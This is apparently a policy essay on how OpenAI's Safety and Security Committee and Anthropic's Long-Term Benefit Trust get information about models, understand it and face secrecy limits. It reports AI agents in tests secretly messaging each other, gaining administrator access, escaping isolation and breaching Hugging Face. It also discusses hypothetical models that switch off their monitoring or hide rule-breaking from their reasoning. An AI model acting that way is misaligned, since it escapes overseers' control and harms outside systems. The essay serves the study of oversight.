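Toner had been in a bitter dispute with Altman, which may have affected her account. But several of her claims are about simple facts, such as whether anyone told the directors about a launch, and Altman's defenders have mostly argued that those facts matter less than she suggests. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the board, despite having full legal control of OpenAI, did not hear about some things it would have wanted to know. It is much less certain whether Altman deliberately hid them.

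### What Kolter's testimony shows about the SSC

Kolter's testimony in the same trial, in May 2026, is the best public evidence of how the SSC gets information. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, and that on many other occasions it had delayed a model by asking for more information or data before its final review. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the court transcript, adds that he reported no pushback from the company when the committee used its authority.

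The committee noticed that information was missing from what it had received, asked for it, and held up the model in the meantime. It would not have done this if it had just accepted management's slides. This is roughly what one would expect if wanting to avoid delay gives managers a reason to answer. The requests for data seem to have been fairly routine, so they may be better evidence of active oversight than the two formal delays.

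But Kolter was describing reviews of models that OpenAI wanted to release. Before a release, the committee knows the model exists, roughly what it can do and when the company hopes to launch it, so it has an obvious reason to ask questions. His testimony does not show whether managers also told the committee about problems it had no reason to ask about, such as a training run that had gone wrong.

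In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter also didn't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted, which makes the delays harder to judge. The SSC is older than the restructuring, so some of the delays may have happened before October 2025. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

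The committee also depends on OpenAI's own staff to produce the data it asks for. Kolter described several internal teams, including ones for guardrails and evaluations, alignment (training models to act in line with human values), investigations, and preparedness, with about 200 people working on safety in total (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, says that OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. If so, the committee lost one of its usual sources when it most needed them, although other teams may have taken over the work.

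### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so it would not have come before the SSC for the kind of review Kolter described. The committee had authority over the model's development, but would have learned of a problem only if someone had told it or if it had asked about research models in general.

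On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published two detailed accounts of the attack, a technical report and a post called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Together they show how far each warning spread within the company. The trouble began in Artifactory, a service that gave AI agents access to software packages without connecting them directly to the internet. Agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving messages for one another there, and some later used Artifactory to reach the internet.

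| Date in 2026 | What came to light | Who is known to have been aware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent was using the message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into other systems | On-call responders, who advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Somebody or something had gained administrator access to Artifactory | Security responders and the leaders of the response |
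| 6 July | Artifactory had a security flaw | JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory |
| 16 July | An attacker had broken into Hugging Face | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers | OpenAI's responders and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models had caused the breach | The public |

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Others in the company already knew about the board, since a team had seen an agent use it in late May and the on-call responders had found it eight days before 5 July. The leaders treated the problem as a security flaw, rebuilt Artifactory and let the tests resume on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

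OpenAI was also slow to connect the attack with its own tests. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The two companies did not work out until 20 July that they were probably investigating the same incident. Even fully candid managers at OpenAI could not have told the SSC about the link on 17 July, because they did not know of it.

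Better monitoring would have helped both the managers and the committee. OpenAI had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI has since estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An overseer who depends on management's reports therefore also depends on which activities management chooses to monitor.

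OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings had contributed to the Hugging Face breach, and that it should have responded sooner to some signals. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate if "OpenAI" includes every employee, but it would be misleading to infer from it that senior managers had all the warnings and ignored them.

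### When the SSC heard

OpenAI (2026) first publicly described the SSC's involvement on 21 July, when it announced that its models were responsible. It said it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions on its research systems and on their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On 28 July, OpenAI added that it would discuss the matter with the committee once the review was complete.

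These statements show that the committee had a role after the attack, but not whether anyone told it about the message board in May, the responders' advice on 27 June or the administrator access found on 5 July. Not For Private Gain, writing after the technical report came out, could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier failures.

It seems unlikely that the leaders of the incident response told the committee about the message board before July, because they didn't know about it themselves. But the team that saw it in May could have told someone else, such as a member of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior safety staff who advise OpenAI's leadership. The leaders of the response did know about the administrator access, and they could have told the committee about it on 5 July. The lack of any public mention of such a report does not show that they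 failed to make one, because boards do not normally publish their briefings.

If the committee did know, it would have hard questions to answer, because OpenAI resumed the tests only two days after discovering that its agents' environment had been badly compromised. Not knowing would be more forgivable, but it would mean that the reporting system failed the committee when the attack could still have been prevented. OpenAI could show whether the committee knew by publishing the date and subject of each briefing, without revealing technical secrets.

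The committee's oversight of the review is also hard to assess. It may have chosen the questions and spoken to the engineers itself, or it may have received summaries from the managers whose processes were being reviewed. OpenAI said in its technical report that teams regularly updated executive leadership during the response, but it described the committee's role only in general terms, as independent oversight at board level.

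On 28 July, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later, it disclosed that on 19 July a model from the same family as Astra, its next major release, had used material left by other agents to give itself administrator access to Artifactory. The statements are consistent, because the second incident took place inside OpenAI's own systems and the model was a different version from Astra. But a committee that would soon have to consider Astra's release needed both facts, and someone who had heard only the July statement would have no obvious reason to ask for more.

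The day before OpenAI announced its role in the breach, it had described a separate case in which a model due for release escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused that model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In September it disclosed several more incidents. OpenAI gave California's attorney general a count of more than 80 losses of control, but it is not publicly known whether the SSC had ever received that count.

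### Anthropic's incidents and the Trust

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its own models had gained access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The news agency Anadolu reported that the faulty tests went back to April. Not For Private Gain attributes such cases to companies accidentally leaving models in environments without proper isolation, and describes OpenAI's incident as more serious.

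It is unconfirmed whether the trustees heard about these incidents before the public did. If they were told late, the timing suggests one innocent explanation. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to look through its old test records, in which case Anthropic's managers may not have known about the incidents until July.

If someone at Anthropic did know in April, the Trust's known rights would not have guaranteed that the trustees found out. The charter's known notice provisions did not cover a break-in by a model, because it is not a transfer, and the trustees were unlikely to request the test records unless they suspected a problem. If Anthropic was still sending them quarterly compliance reports, an employee could easily have classified a badly configured test as an engineering mistake and left it out.

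The trustees' best chance of finding out was probably through the directors they had appointed, two of whom were on the board's safety and risk committee in October. But those directors are part-time too, and would have needed to know which tests to ask about. A standing request to be told whenever a model leaves its test environment would be more useful than a request about any single case.

### Reports that do not pass through management

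An overseer can reduce this dependence by hearing from people other than managers. OpenAI's board did so in 2023. Toner testified that Murati and co-founder Ilya Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the decision to dismiss Altman, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever has confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board. Both were senior executives, but they went around the chief executive and told the board things it had apparently not learned in its meetings.

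The episode also shows the limits of relying on insiders. Murati privately supported the dismissal while discussing Altman's possible return with him, and more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The board refused to explain its reasons to Altman, possibly to protect its sources, and this refusal made the decision look arbitrary. An overseer that acts on confidential reports may also need evidence it can show to others.

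Nobody had to send those documents to the board. The closest thing to a compulsory channel for staff warnings is in SB 53, a California law on large AI developers that took effect in January 2026. The company must give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report internally a substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. It must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but must leave out any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

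At Anthropic, such a report should reach the directors appointed by the Trust, but the trustees are not directors and the law gives them no right to it. At OpenAI, it should reach the PBC's directors, who include most of the Foundation's board, and Kolter, as an observer. SB 53 does not mention the SSC, so this route to the committee depends on reading the law together with the California memorandum.

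The route is also slow. If a member of the team that saw the message board in late May had filed an anonymous report on 1 June, OpenAI could legally have waited until the end of August to pass it to the directors, more than six weeks after the attack. The employee would also have had to believe that a few agents leaving each other notes posed a substantial danger to the public, which was far from obvious at the time.

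In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to members of the board. Anthropic did not promise to send individual reports to the trustees, who would have depended on the officer's regular updates.

OpenAI plans to change how its employees handle warnings by defining which kinds of model misbehavior they must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, the people on call should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These changes should get warnings to the right engineers much faster than in May and June. But the published plan doesn't require anyone to notify the SSC, so the committee would still hear of a warning only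 if someone decided to tell it. OpenAI could easily fix this by automatically sending the committee a copy of every severe alert.

Outside evaluators are another possible source of information. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, to investigate its agents' behavior in the Hugging Face attack. The two organizations published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report, so the SSC could read their conclusions without relying on a summary by OpenAI's managers. But they began work after the damage was done, and OpenAI decided to invite them.

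CrowdStrike, a security company, also checked OpenAI's account of what its agents had done. OpenAI's outside lawyers had hired CrowdStrike to assist them. This arrangement is common after a security breach and can make an expert's work confidential in the same way as legal advice. The committee might have received everything CrowdStrike found, but OpenAI would have had some grounds for limiting who saw it.

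OpenAI's rules do not guarantee that outside evaluators will be involved before the next incident. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, commits the company to working with outside testers. But in the newer Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53 and European rules, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input", as Not For Private Gain points out. The Preparedness Framework also lets the SSC require reports from OpenAI's leadership, which is useful but still leaves the committee dependent on what management tells it.

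No known rule requires outside evaluators to send their findings to the SSC or the Trust. An evaluator that found a model had switched off its monitoring would normally tell the company that hired it, and might have promised not to tell anyone else. The SSC could state in advance that it will approve a release only if it receives the evaluator's full report directly. The Trust could only request such a report under its private agreement with Anthropic.

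## How much technical detail the members can absorb

Even if an outside evaluator sent its full report straight to the SSC or the Trust, somebody there would still have to understand it. How much technical detail either body can absorb depends on its members' expertise and time, their staff, and the independent advice they can get. More of one can partly make up for less of another. For example, a trustee who has never trained a model could still understand a test report with a free week and a good adviser.

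Suppose the engineers in the launch example ran their test 1,000 times, and the model switched off its monitoring software in three runs, a rate of 0.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.9%. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, even the lowest of those rates would mean about 600 cases a day.

Anyone who knows statistics well could work that out. But a reader would need to know about AI to ask whether the model could detect that it was being tested, whether its instructions had invited the behavior, and whether the engineers would have noticed a subtler attempt.

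### Who the members are

The table lists the Trust's members on 21 October 2026, when one of its five seats was vacant, and the known members of the SSC.

| Member | Body | Field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Trust | Global health; runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | Trust | National security; runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
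| Ben Bernanke | Trust | Economics and central banking |
| Chris Stubbs | Trust | Astrophysics |
| Zico Kolter (chair) | SSC | Machine learning |
| Paul Christiano | SSC | AI alignment |
| Adam D'Angelo | SSC | Software; runs the question-and-answer site Quora |
| Nicole Seligman | SSC | Law; former general counsel of Sony |
| Paul Nakasone | SSC | Cybersecurity and intelligence; retired general who led the National Security Agency |

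The last three rows are less certain than the rest. OpenAI named D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone to the committee in September 2024, when it also made Kolter the chair, but the membership may have changed since. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a set of automated fact checks, lists D'Angelo as a committee member in October 2025, and Longterm Wiki also lists Seligman as one. But the announcement that both entries rely on clearly confirms only that they were on the Foundation's board.

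Anthropic says in its prospectus that the Trust's members have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The October trustees cover the last three subjects well, but none has made a career in AI safety. The blogger thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

However, Christiano was the only AI safety researcher among the original five trustees. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Shah and Kanika Bahl came from global health and development. Zachary Robinson came from effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The early trustees were, on the whole, closer to the people who study those risks than their successors are, but most could not have checked a safety test themselves.

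Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Fontaine joined in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). In January 2026 Bahl and Robinson finished their terms, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee. Explaining the choice in Anthropic's (2026) announcement, Shah pointed to AI's growing role in competition between countries and said the Trust "needs leaders who understand these dynamics". Bernanke joined in July, and Anthropic emphasized his knowledge of how economies react to disruption.

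These appointments make sense if the Trust's main concern is how AI will affect governments, jobs and international security, but they help much less with judging whether a particular model is safe to release.

Stubbs is a partial exception. He is not an AI researcher, but he helped show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a result that depended on careful measurement. He also belongs to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the American government on defense and technology, so he has experience assessing other people's technical programs as an outsider. Kahn reports that Stubbs has written about how to keep research reproducible when an AI model can give different answers to the same question. That problem is closely related to the three bad runs in 1,000. Bernanke, who won a Nobel prize for research on banks and financial crises, would have no trouble with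 the statistics either.

Turnover may be a bigger problem than the trustees' professional backgrounds. By October 2026, Shah was the only original trustee left, and two of the other three had joined since July. Cuéllar left after about seven months to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A new trustee must learn how the company tests its models, which teams do the work and what went wrong last time. The Trust loses much of that knowledge when a trustee leaves, and Cuéllar took his to the company that the Trust oversees.

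### Christiano's move to the SSC

Christiano has served on both bodies. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, where he did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became one of the Trust's first members in 2023. He left the Trust for a job at the government's new AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he kept a government advisory post and will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI.

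In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) worried that AI systems could soon do AI research without people, with better systems then building still better ones. He thought full automation could easily take anywhere from several months to several years, and that the six months after it might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. He noted that companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He cited recent incidents as evidence that this was more than a theoretical possibility.

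He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as a rough statement of his own beliefs, not the output of a model. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and because he hoped to give the committee expertise at a critical moment.

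Christiano wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. Outsiders cannot yet say much about the SSC by that standard because so little of its work is public.

He can use his knowledge more directly on the SSC than he could on the Trust. As a trustee, he could have recognized the three bad runs as a serious warning, but to stop the launch he would have had to convince his fellow trustees, and they would have had to convince the directors they had chosen. On the SSC, he can ask for another 10,000 runs and propose that the committee withhold approval until the engineers have done them. His move does not show that he thinks the SSC is the better overseer, because he did not compare the two.

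The appointment also improves the committee's information. The California memorandum gives only the SSC's chair a right to attend the PBC's board meetings, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would also attend them as a non-voting observer, so he does not have to rely entirely on Kolter and the shared directors for accounts of the meetings. It is unclear from the announcement whether a contract secures this seat or the PBC could withdraw it. His appointment also seems to meet the memorandum's requirement for a second Foundation director who is not on the PBC's board, several weeks before the deadline.

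Kolter now has a colleague who can challenge him on technical points. Before September 2026 he was the only AI researcher known to be on the committee. If he had misread an evaluation, the other members might not have noticed.

### An illustrative reading load

Neither company has said how many hours a month these jobs take, so the following estimate only illustrates whether a part-time member could keep up with the documents one company publishes in a quarter.

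Anthropic released at least three major models between July and September 2026: Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Developers usually release such models with a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. If each of the three newer models had a card of that length, and the company also produced one 100-page risk report, a broader assessment of the dangers from its models, the total would be about 460 pages.

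At three minutes a page, a member would need 23 hours to read everything once. At six minutes a page, which leaves some time to check a graph or look up a term, it would take 46 hours. The table compares these figures with the hours available to a member who works one or two eight-hour days a month.

| Reading speed | Hours needed | Share of one day a month (24 hours a quarter) | Share of two days a month (48 hours a quarter) |
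| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 minutes a page | 23 | 96% | 48% |
| 6 minutes a page | 46 | 192% | 96% |

Only a quick reader with two days a month has much time left for meetings, interviews with board candidates, or other work. The estimate could easily be too low or too high. It leaves out smaller releases, and real cards may be much longer than 120 pages. But members don't have to read every page, and a sensible member would skip the sections on coding benchmarks.

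The members could also divide the reading. If each of four trustees took 115 pages, each would finish in less than 12 hours, even at the slower reading speed. But a problem in one document may look serious only to someone who has read a detail in another. Dividing the reading also works best when the trustees can follow the material equally well. An economist assigned the chapter on biological weapons might miss what a biologist would notice.

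The SSC also has to read to a deadline. If managers gave it a 120-page draft a week before a launch, each member would need 12 hours that week to read it carefully, on top of another job. The company has already decided what to include in a system card, so the committee might also want the test logs or the engineers' disagreements about them, which would take far longer to read.

If Christiano's forecast about automated research is right, models could arrive much faster. Six major releases in a quarter instead of three would bring the total to 820 pages, or 82 hours of reading at the careful pace. A member with two days a month could not read it all and would depend on someone else's summary.

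### Who helps the members

One full-time analyst works about 480 hours in a 12-week quarter, ten times as many as a member who gives two days a month. The analyst could read all 460 pages carefully in little more than a week, then spend the rest of the quarter talking to engineers and following up on earlier warnings. A small staff would therefore add more capacity to either body than another part-time member would. But the staff would have to answer to the overseer, because summaries written by the company's managers would leave the members as dependent on those managers as before.

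Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had no such staff publicly known by September 2026, although its agreements with the attorneys general entitle it to people and resources from the PBC. The Foundation also had no chief executive, which the campaign thought was probably limiting its oversight.

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. They were for grants and administration, as Observer (2026) reported:

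- Jacob Trefethen, for life sciences and curing diseases;
- Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, for AI resilience;
- Anna Makanju, for work with civil society and philanthropy;
- Robert Kaiden, as chief financial officer;
- Jeff Arnold, as director of operations.

Zaremba could probably be the most useful of the five to the SSC. His program covers model safety, young users and biological threats, and he knows OpenAI's technology well. But his job is to run a grant program, and the committee might want someone with fewer ties to the company.

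The Foundation could probably afford its own technical analysts. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year on its programs, and five analysts at $500,000 each would cost $2.5 million, or 0.25% of that. A more likely obstacle than money is that its leaders do not see oversight as work that needs its own employees.

Bret Taylor testified that the nonprofit is "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", which fits that explanation. Not For Private Gain accepts that the nonprofit was never meant to do safety research, and objects mainly to his description of the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was not talking about the SSC, and a committee can oversee safety without doing research. But if Taylor, who chairs both boards, thinks of the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants, he may not see why the committee needs analysts.

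The OpenAI Foundation may have hired oversight staff since. Its list of news from the autumn includes Christiano's appointment, an invitation to help build the Foundation, and several items about grants and public data, but no announcement of oversight staff. This is weak evidence that it has hired none, because an organization might not announce hiring an analyst.

The Foundation could also use the PBC's employees, who know the models better than any outsider. But they would go back to managers whose work they had just helped criticize, so they cannot fully replace people who work only for the committee.

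Even less is known about any staff the Trust may have. As of October 2026, it was not publicly known whether the Trust had staff or a budget. loops notes that the Trust does not have to make public filings about its trust agreement, whereas the Foundation, as a charity, files public tax returns. The trustees' agreement with Anthropic lets them request resources, which might pay for an analyst, but it is not publicly known whether they have asked for one.

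Independent advisers could help when a question is too specialized for a small staff. If the SSC doubted OpenAI's tests for biological risks, it could ask a virologist to spend a few days reviewing them. It would need its own lawyer if the PBC claimed that a contract barred the virologist from seeing the results. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own counsel.

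### What research on outside directors found

Long before AI, companies had to decide how much to rely on part-time outside directors. Researchers find these directors' effects hard to measure because companies choose their own boards. For example, a struggling company may bring in outsiders to rescue it, and a simple comparison would then make outside directors look harmful.

*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used a change in the rules to get around this problem. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, new American rules in the early 2000s required listed companies to have more independent boards. Many companies already complied, but others had to add outside directors. The economists compared the companies' performance after the change, using measures such as profitability and stock returns.

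They also estimated how hard it was for an outsider to learn about each company. They treated a company as easier to learn about if more stock analysts followed it and if the analysts' profit forecasts were more accurate and closer to one another.

Outside directors improved performance where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get. On average the two effects largely cancelled out, which may be why earlier studies found little evidence that independent boards made much difference. The finding also fits the theory, described earlier, that a chief executive may tell an independent board less.

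By the study's measure, information about Anthropic would have looked hard to get when it was a private company. A stock market listing usually attracts analysts, so by the same measure it should make information about a company easier to get. But analysts forecast profits, and they have no better access to unpublished safety tests than anyone else. Anthropic's trustees could therefore still struggle to understand its models even if investors came to understand its business very well.

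The study measured benefits to stockholders, not to the public, so it does not show that the Trust or the SSC makes AI more dangerous. A bad outside director in an ordinary company might slow a profitable decision, but slowing a launch may be what an AI overseer ought to do. Still, the study gives a good reason to doubt that independence is enough. Better reports, a full-time analyst and members who stay long enough to learn the company would all make it easier for an overseer to become informed.

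### Whether the members should be technical experts

The main argument for having technical members is that they are more likely to know what to ask. Kolter testified that the SSC had delayed models by requesting more data, which a committee can do only if it notices what is missing. A trustee who reads that a model passed a test for dangerous behavior may not think to ask whether the model detected that it was being tested. Advisers can help answer such questions, but members still have to recognize when to consult them.

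Members without technical knowledge also have trouble when experts disagree. Suppose Anthropic's engineers blame the three bad runs on a fault in the test, while an outside evaluator thinks the model was trying to avoid supervision. Both sound confident and use terms the trustees only half understand. The trustees might side with the more polished speaker or with the people they have known longer, usually the company's staff.

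Defenders of a more general membership reply that neither body runs evaluations. They think the members mainly need good judgment, the courage to say no, and advisers they trust. A former central banker has made decisions in a crisis with incomplete information, and a national security expert has learned to distrust reassuring briefings.

Filling these bodies with AI researchers also has practical drawbacks. The field is small, and many of its leading people have worked at the companies or have friends there. Christiano once led a team at the company he now oversees. His experience makes it harder for managers to mislead him, but an outsider might worry more about old loyalties. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of labor markets or diplomacy, which the Trust has to think about too.

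The reply is fairly strong for the Trust, because trustees choose directors, and they can judge whether a candidate is honest, independent and willing to question a chief executive without being able to read an evaluation themselves. They can also choose a director who has the technical knowledge. Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, resigned in May 2026 from one of the Anthropic board seats that the Trust fills. The seat was still vacant in early October, when loops urged the trustees to fill it.

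An AI safety researcher could do more as a director than as a member of the Trust, because a director can ask for raw test results and bring in help to examine them. The board's safety and risk committee would be an obvious place for such a director. It had two members in October. Chris Liddell is a former White House official, according to The Standard. Vas Narasimhan must know a great deal about weighing evidence from clinical trials through his work at Novartis, and some of that knowledge should apply to tests of AI models.

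The reply is weaker when the trustees must decide whether to remove a director. If a director dismissed the three bad runs as a fault in the test, the trustees would have to judge whether that was a reasonable mistake or negligence. They could not ask the director to settle it, and Anthropic's managers might have approved the same explanation. At least one trustee should be able to follow the argument, and the Trust should have the money to get a second opinion. Stubbs may be able to follow the argument, but he would probably need help with questions specific to AI.

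The SSC is in a different position because it rules on releases. It may have to decide whether a safeguard works, whether a test was realistic, or whether an incident in training makes a new model too risky. Members need technical knowledge as well as good judgment, because they have to understand a risk before they can decide whether it is acceptable. The committee has only days or weeks for each model, so it cannot easily wait until a problem appears to look for an adviser.

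The other members are still useful. Nakasone knows how attackers get into computer systems, which matters after the Hugging Face incident, and a lawyer like Seligman may notice when a carefully worded answer avoids the question. Whether a 1% chance of serious harm is too high also depends partly on values, on which AI researchers have no special authority. But these members can contribute much more if someone other than the managers who want to launch the model gives them a sound technical account of the risk.

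Kolter and Christiano can give the other committee members an independent explanation of the company's tests, but both are part-time, and no staff are known to work for the committee. If both were ill or traveling in the week before a launch, the other members would have to delay the model or rely on the company's own explanation.

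## Whether secrecy rules limit what members may see

Even the most expert member of the SSC or the Trust can judge a model only from what the company lets them see. Security staff often restrict sensitive information through a need-to-know rule, which gives it only to people whose work requires it. Overseers of a dangerous model need a lot of information, so the rule should not deny it to them. But if managers decide how much an overseer needs to know, they can use the rule to avoid awkward questions.

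### Six kinds of secret

AI companies keep secrets for several unrelated reasons, and a good reason for withholding one kind may not apply to another.

| Secret | Why an overseer might need it | What could stand in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | To have an independent expert test the model | Controls on access and copying |
| Training methods | To judge whether a new technique makes a model harder to monitor | Protection of trade secrets |
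| Unpatched vulnerabilities | To decide whether risky tests can continue | The custom of keeping a flaw secret until there is a fix |
| Classified government work | To check that safeguards hold in military use | Clearance law |
| Legal advice | To check a claim that lawyers approved a decision | Attorney-client privilege |
| Market-sensitive information | To hear early about a failed test or a delayed launch | Insider-trading and fair-disclosure law |

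The California memorandum expressly conditions the Foundation's access to only the first two, because paragraph 13 protects the value of intellectual property. Morley and colleagues give customer confidentiality and unreasonable expense as examples of exceptions for the Trust, but neither matches anything in the table.

Overseers have the least need for the weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards indefinitely, while someone who steals a test report learns only what the model did, which may embarrass the company or give an attacker ideas.

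A committee can also have a model tested without holding its weights. Paragraph 13 mentions APIs, which let outside software send requests to a model while the weights stay on the company's computers. In the launch example, an expert working for the overseer could use an API to repeat the test in which the model switched off its monitoring software. Some tests require examining the calculations inside the model, but the expert could do those at the company's offices and leave with only the results.

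Training methods are harder to separate from their effects. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain mentioned a rumor that OpenAI had built Astra with a new technique that made the model smarter and cheaper but harder to monitor. If the rumor was true, the SSC had to know about the technique to decide whether the tradeoff was acceptable, though it did not need the code.

The details of a method sometimes matter. Suppose engineers penalize a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions breaking a rule, and such mentions fall by 90%. The model may have stopped breaking rules, or it may only have stopped writing about them. A member who sees the 90% figure but doesn't know how the engineers achieved it might not know to ask which happened.

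Members can usually learn what they need to know about a vulnerability without seeing the details that would help an attacker. After OpenAI's agents broke into Artifactory, the SSC needed to know whether the flaw was still open and whether other agents could reach it, but not how to exploit it. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) credits its Claude models with helping defenders find more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software. A list of the unfixed ones would be extremely useful to a criminal, while a trustee would learn more from the proportion fixed and the name of the person responsible for the rest.

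### Need-to-know rules inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict sensitive work to selected staff. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI used "information tenting", under which only people admitted to a project could discuss it in shared offices. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people would have to authorize access to model weights, and that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold them.

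The limit on outgoing data protects a model's weights because they are such large files. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit was 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 56 hours to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. A 5-megabyte test report would take half a second, so the limit wouldn't stop anyone from sending one to a trustee.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI described isolated testing environments for Astra, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. These measures restrict what people and software can do with the model, and a committee could read about its behavior without weakening them.

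It is unconfirmed whether either company's internal security policy mentions trustees, Foundation directors or the SSC. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the SSC require reports from the company's leaders. That power would make little sense if security staff could withhold the reports because the committee had no need to know.

Managers can also withhold information from an overseer without refusing a request. If only 30 people know that a project exists, a committee member outside that group has no reason to ask about it. Each company could reduce this problem by giving its overseers a list of all restricted projects, with a sentence on each one's purpose and the name of someone to ask.

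Kolter testified that he had met no pushback when the SSC used its authority. Not For Private Gain criticizes the Foundation's oversight in detail but does not report a refusal on security grounds. Whether either company has privately refused such a request is unconfirmed.

### Paragraphs 10 and 13 compared

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) treats secrecy differently in two provisions. Paragraph 10 gives the SSC's chair the PBC board's papers on safety and security, with no express security exception. Paragraph 13 gives the Foundation access to research and employees, but any arrangement for access to research or intellectual property must preserve the intellectual property's value.

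The same document could therefore reach Kolter on different terms. If managers give the PBC's board a paper about a new training method, he should receive it under paragraph 10 without conditions. If the paper stays with the researchers and the Foundation asks for it under paragraph 13, the PBC could insist that somebody read it at the company's offices. Managers who worry about leaks might put less in the board's papers. This would restrict what Kolter sees without breaching paragraph 10, because his right covers only what the PBC's directors receive.

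The condition in paragraph 13 is also narrower than a general security exception. It protects the commercial value of research, and a report that a model switched off its monitoring has little commercial value. The PBC might argue that sharing the report would be dangerous, but it would have to rely on the paragraph's general wording about acting reasonably. The Foundation's board makes the final decision about what the Foundation reasonably needs.

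Neither paragraph has an exception for legal advice, but the PBC's lawyers could reasonably want the observers to leave the room during discussions of it. A company can lose attorney-client privilege if it shares its lawyers' advice with outsiders. Kolter and Christiano are not directors of the PBC, so an opponent in a lawsuit might argue that the PBC gave up its privilege by discussing the advice in front of them.

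However, the committee may need that advice. Mira Murati testified about Altman's claim that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review, and the simplest way to check such a claim is to read what the lawyers wrote. The Foundation and the PBC could reduce the risk by agreeing in writing that they share a legal interest and will both keep the advice confidential. A court might not accept this agreement in every dispute, and it would be harder to defend if the Foundation and the PBC were in conflict over the model.

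### The argument for restricting access

The case for keeping overseers away from sensitive material is that every extra reader adds risk, part-time outsiders are easier targets than employees, and overseers can judge well enough from summaries.

Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but how much depends on how many people already have access. If each of n readers has a chance q of leaking a document in a year, and the readers act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table uses an invented figure, a 0.1% chance that each employee leaks, to show how the risk changes when five overseers are also given access.

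| Employees with access | Chance of a leak without overseers | With five overseers as risky as employees | With five overseers five times as risky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 39.7% | 40.9% |

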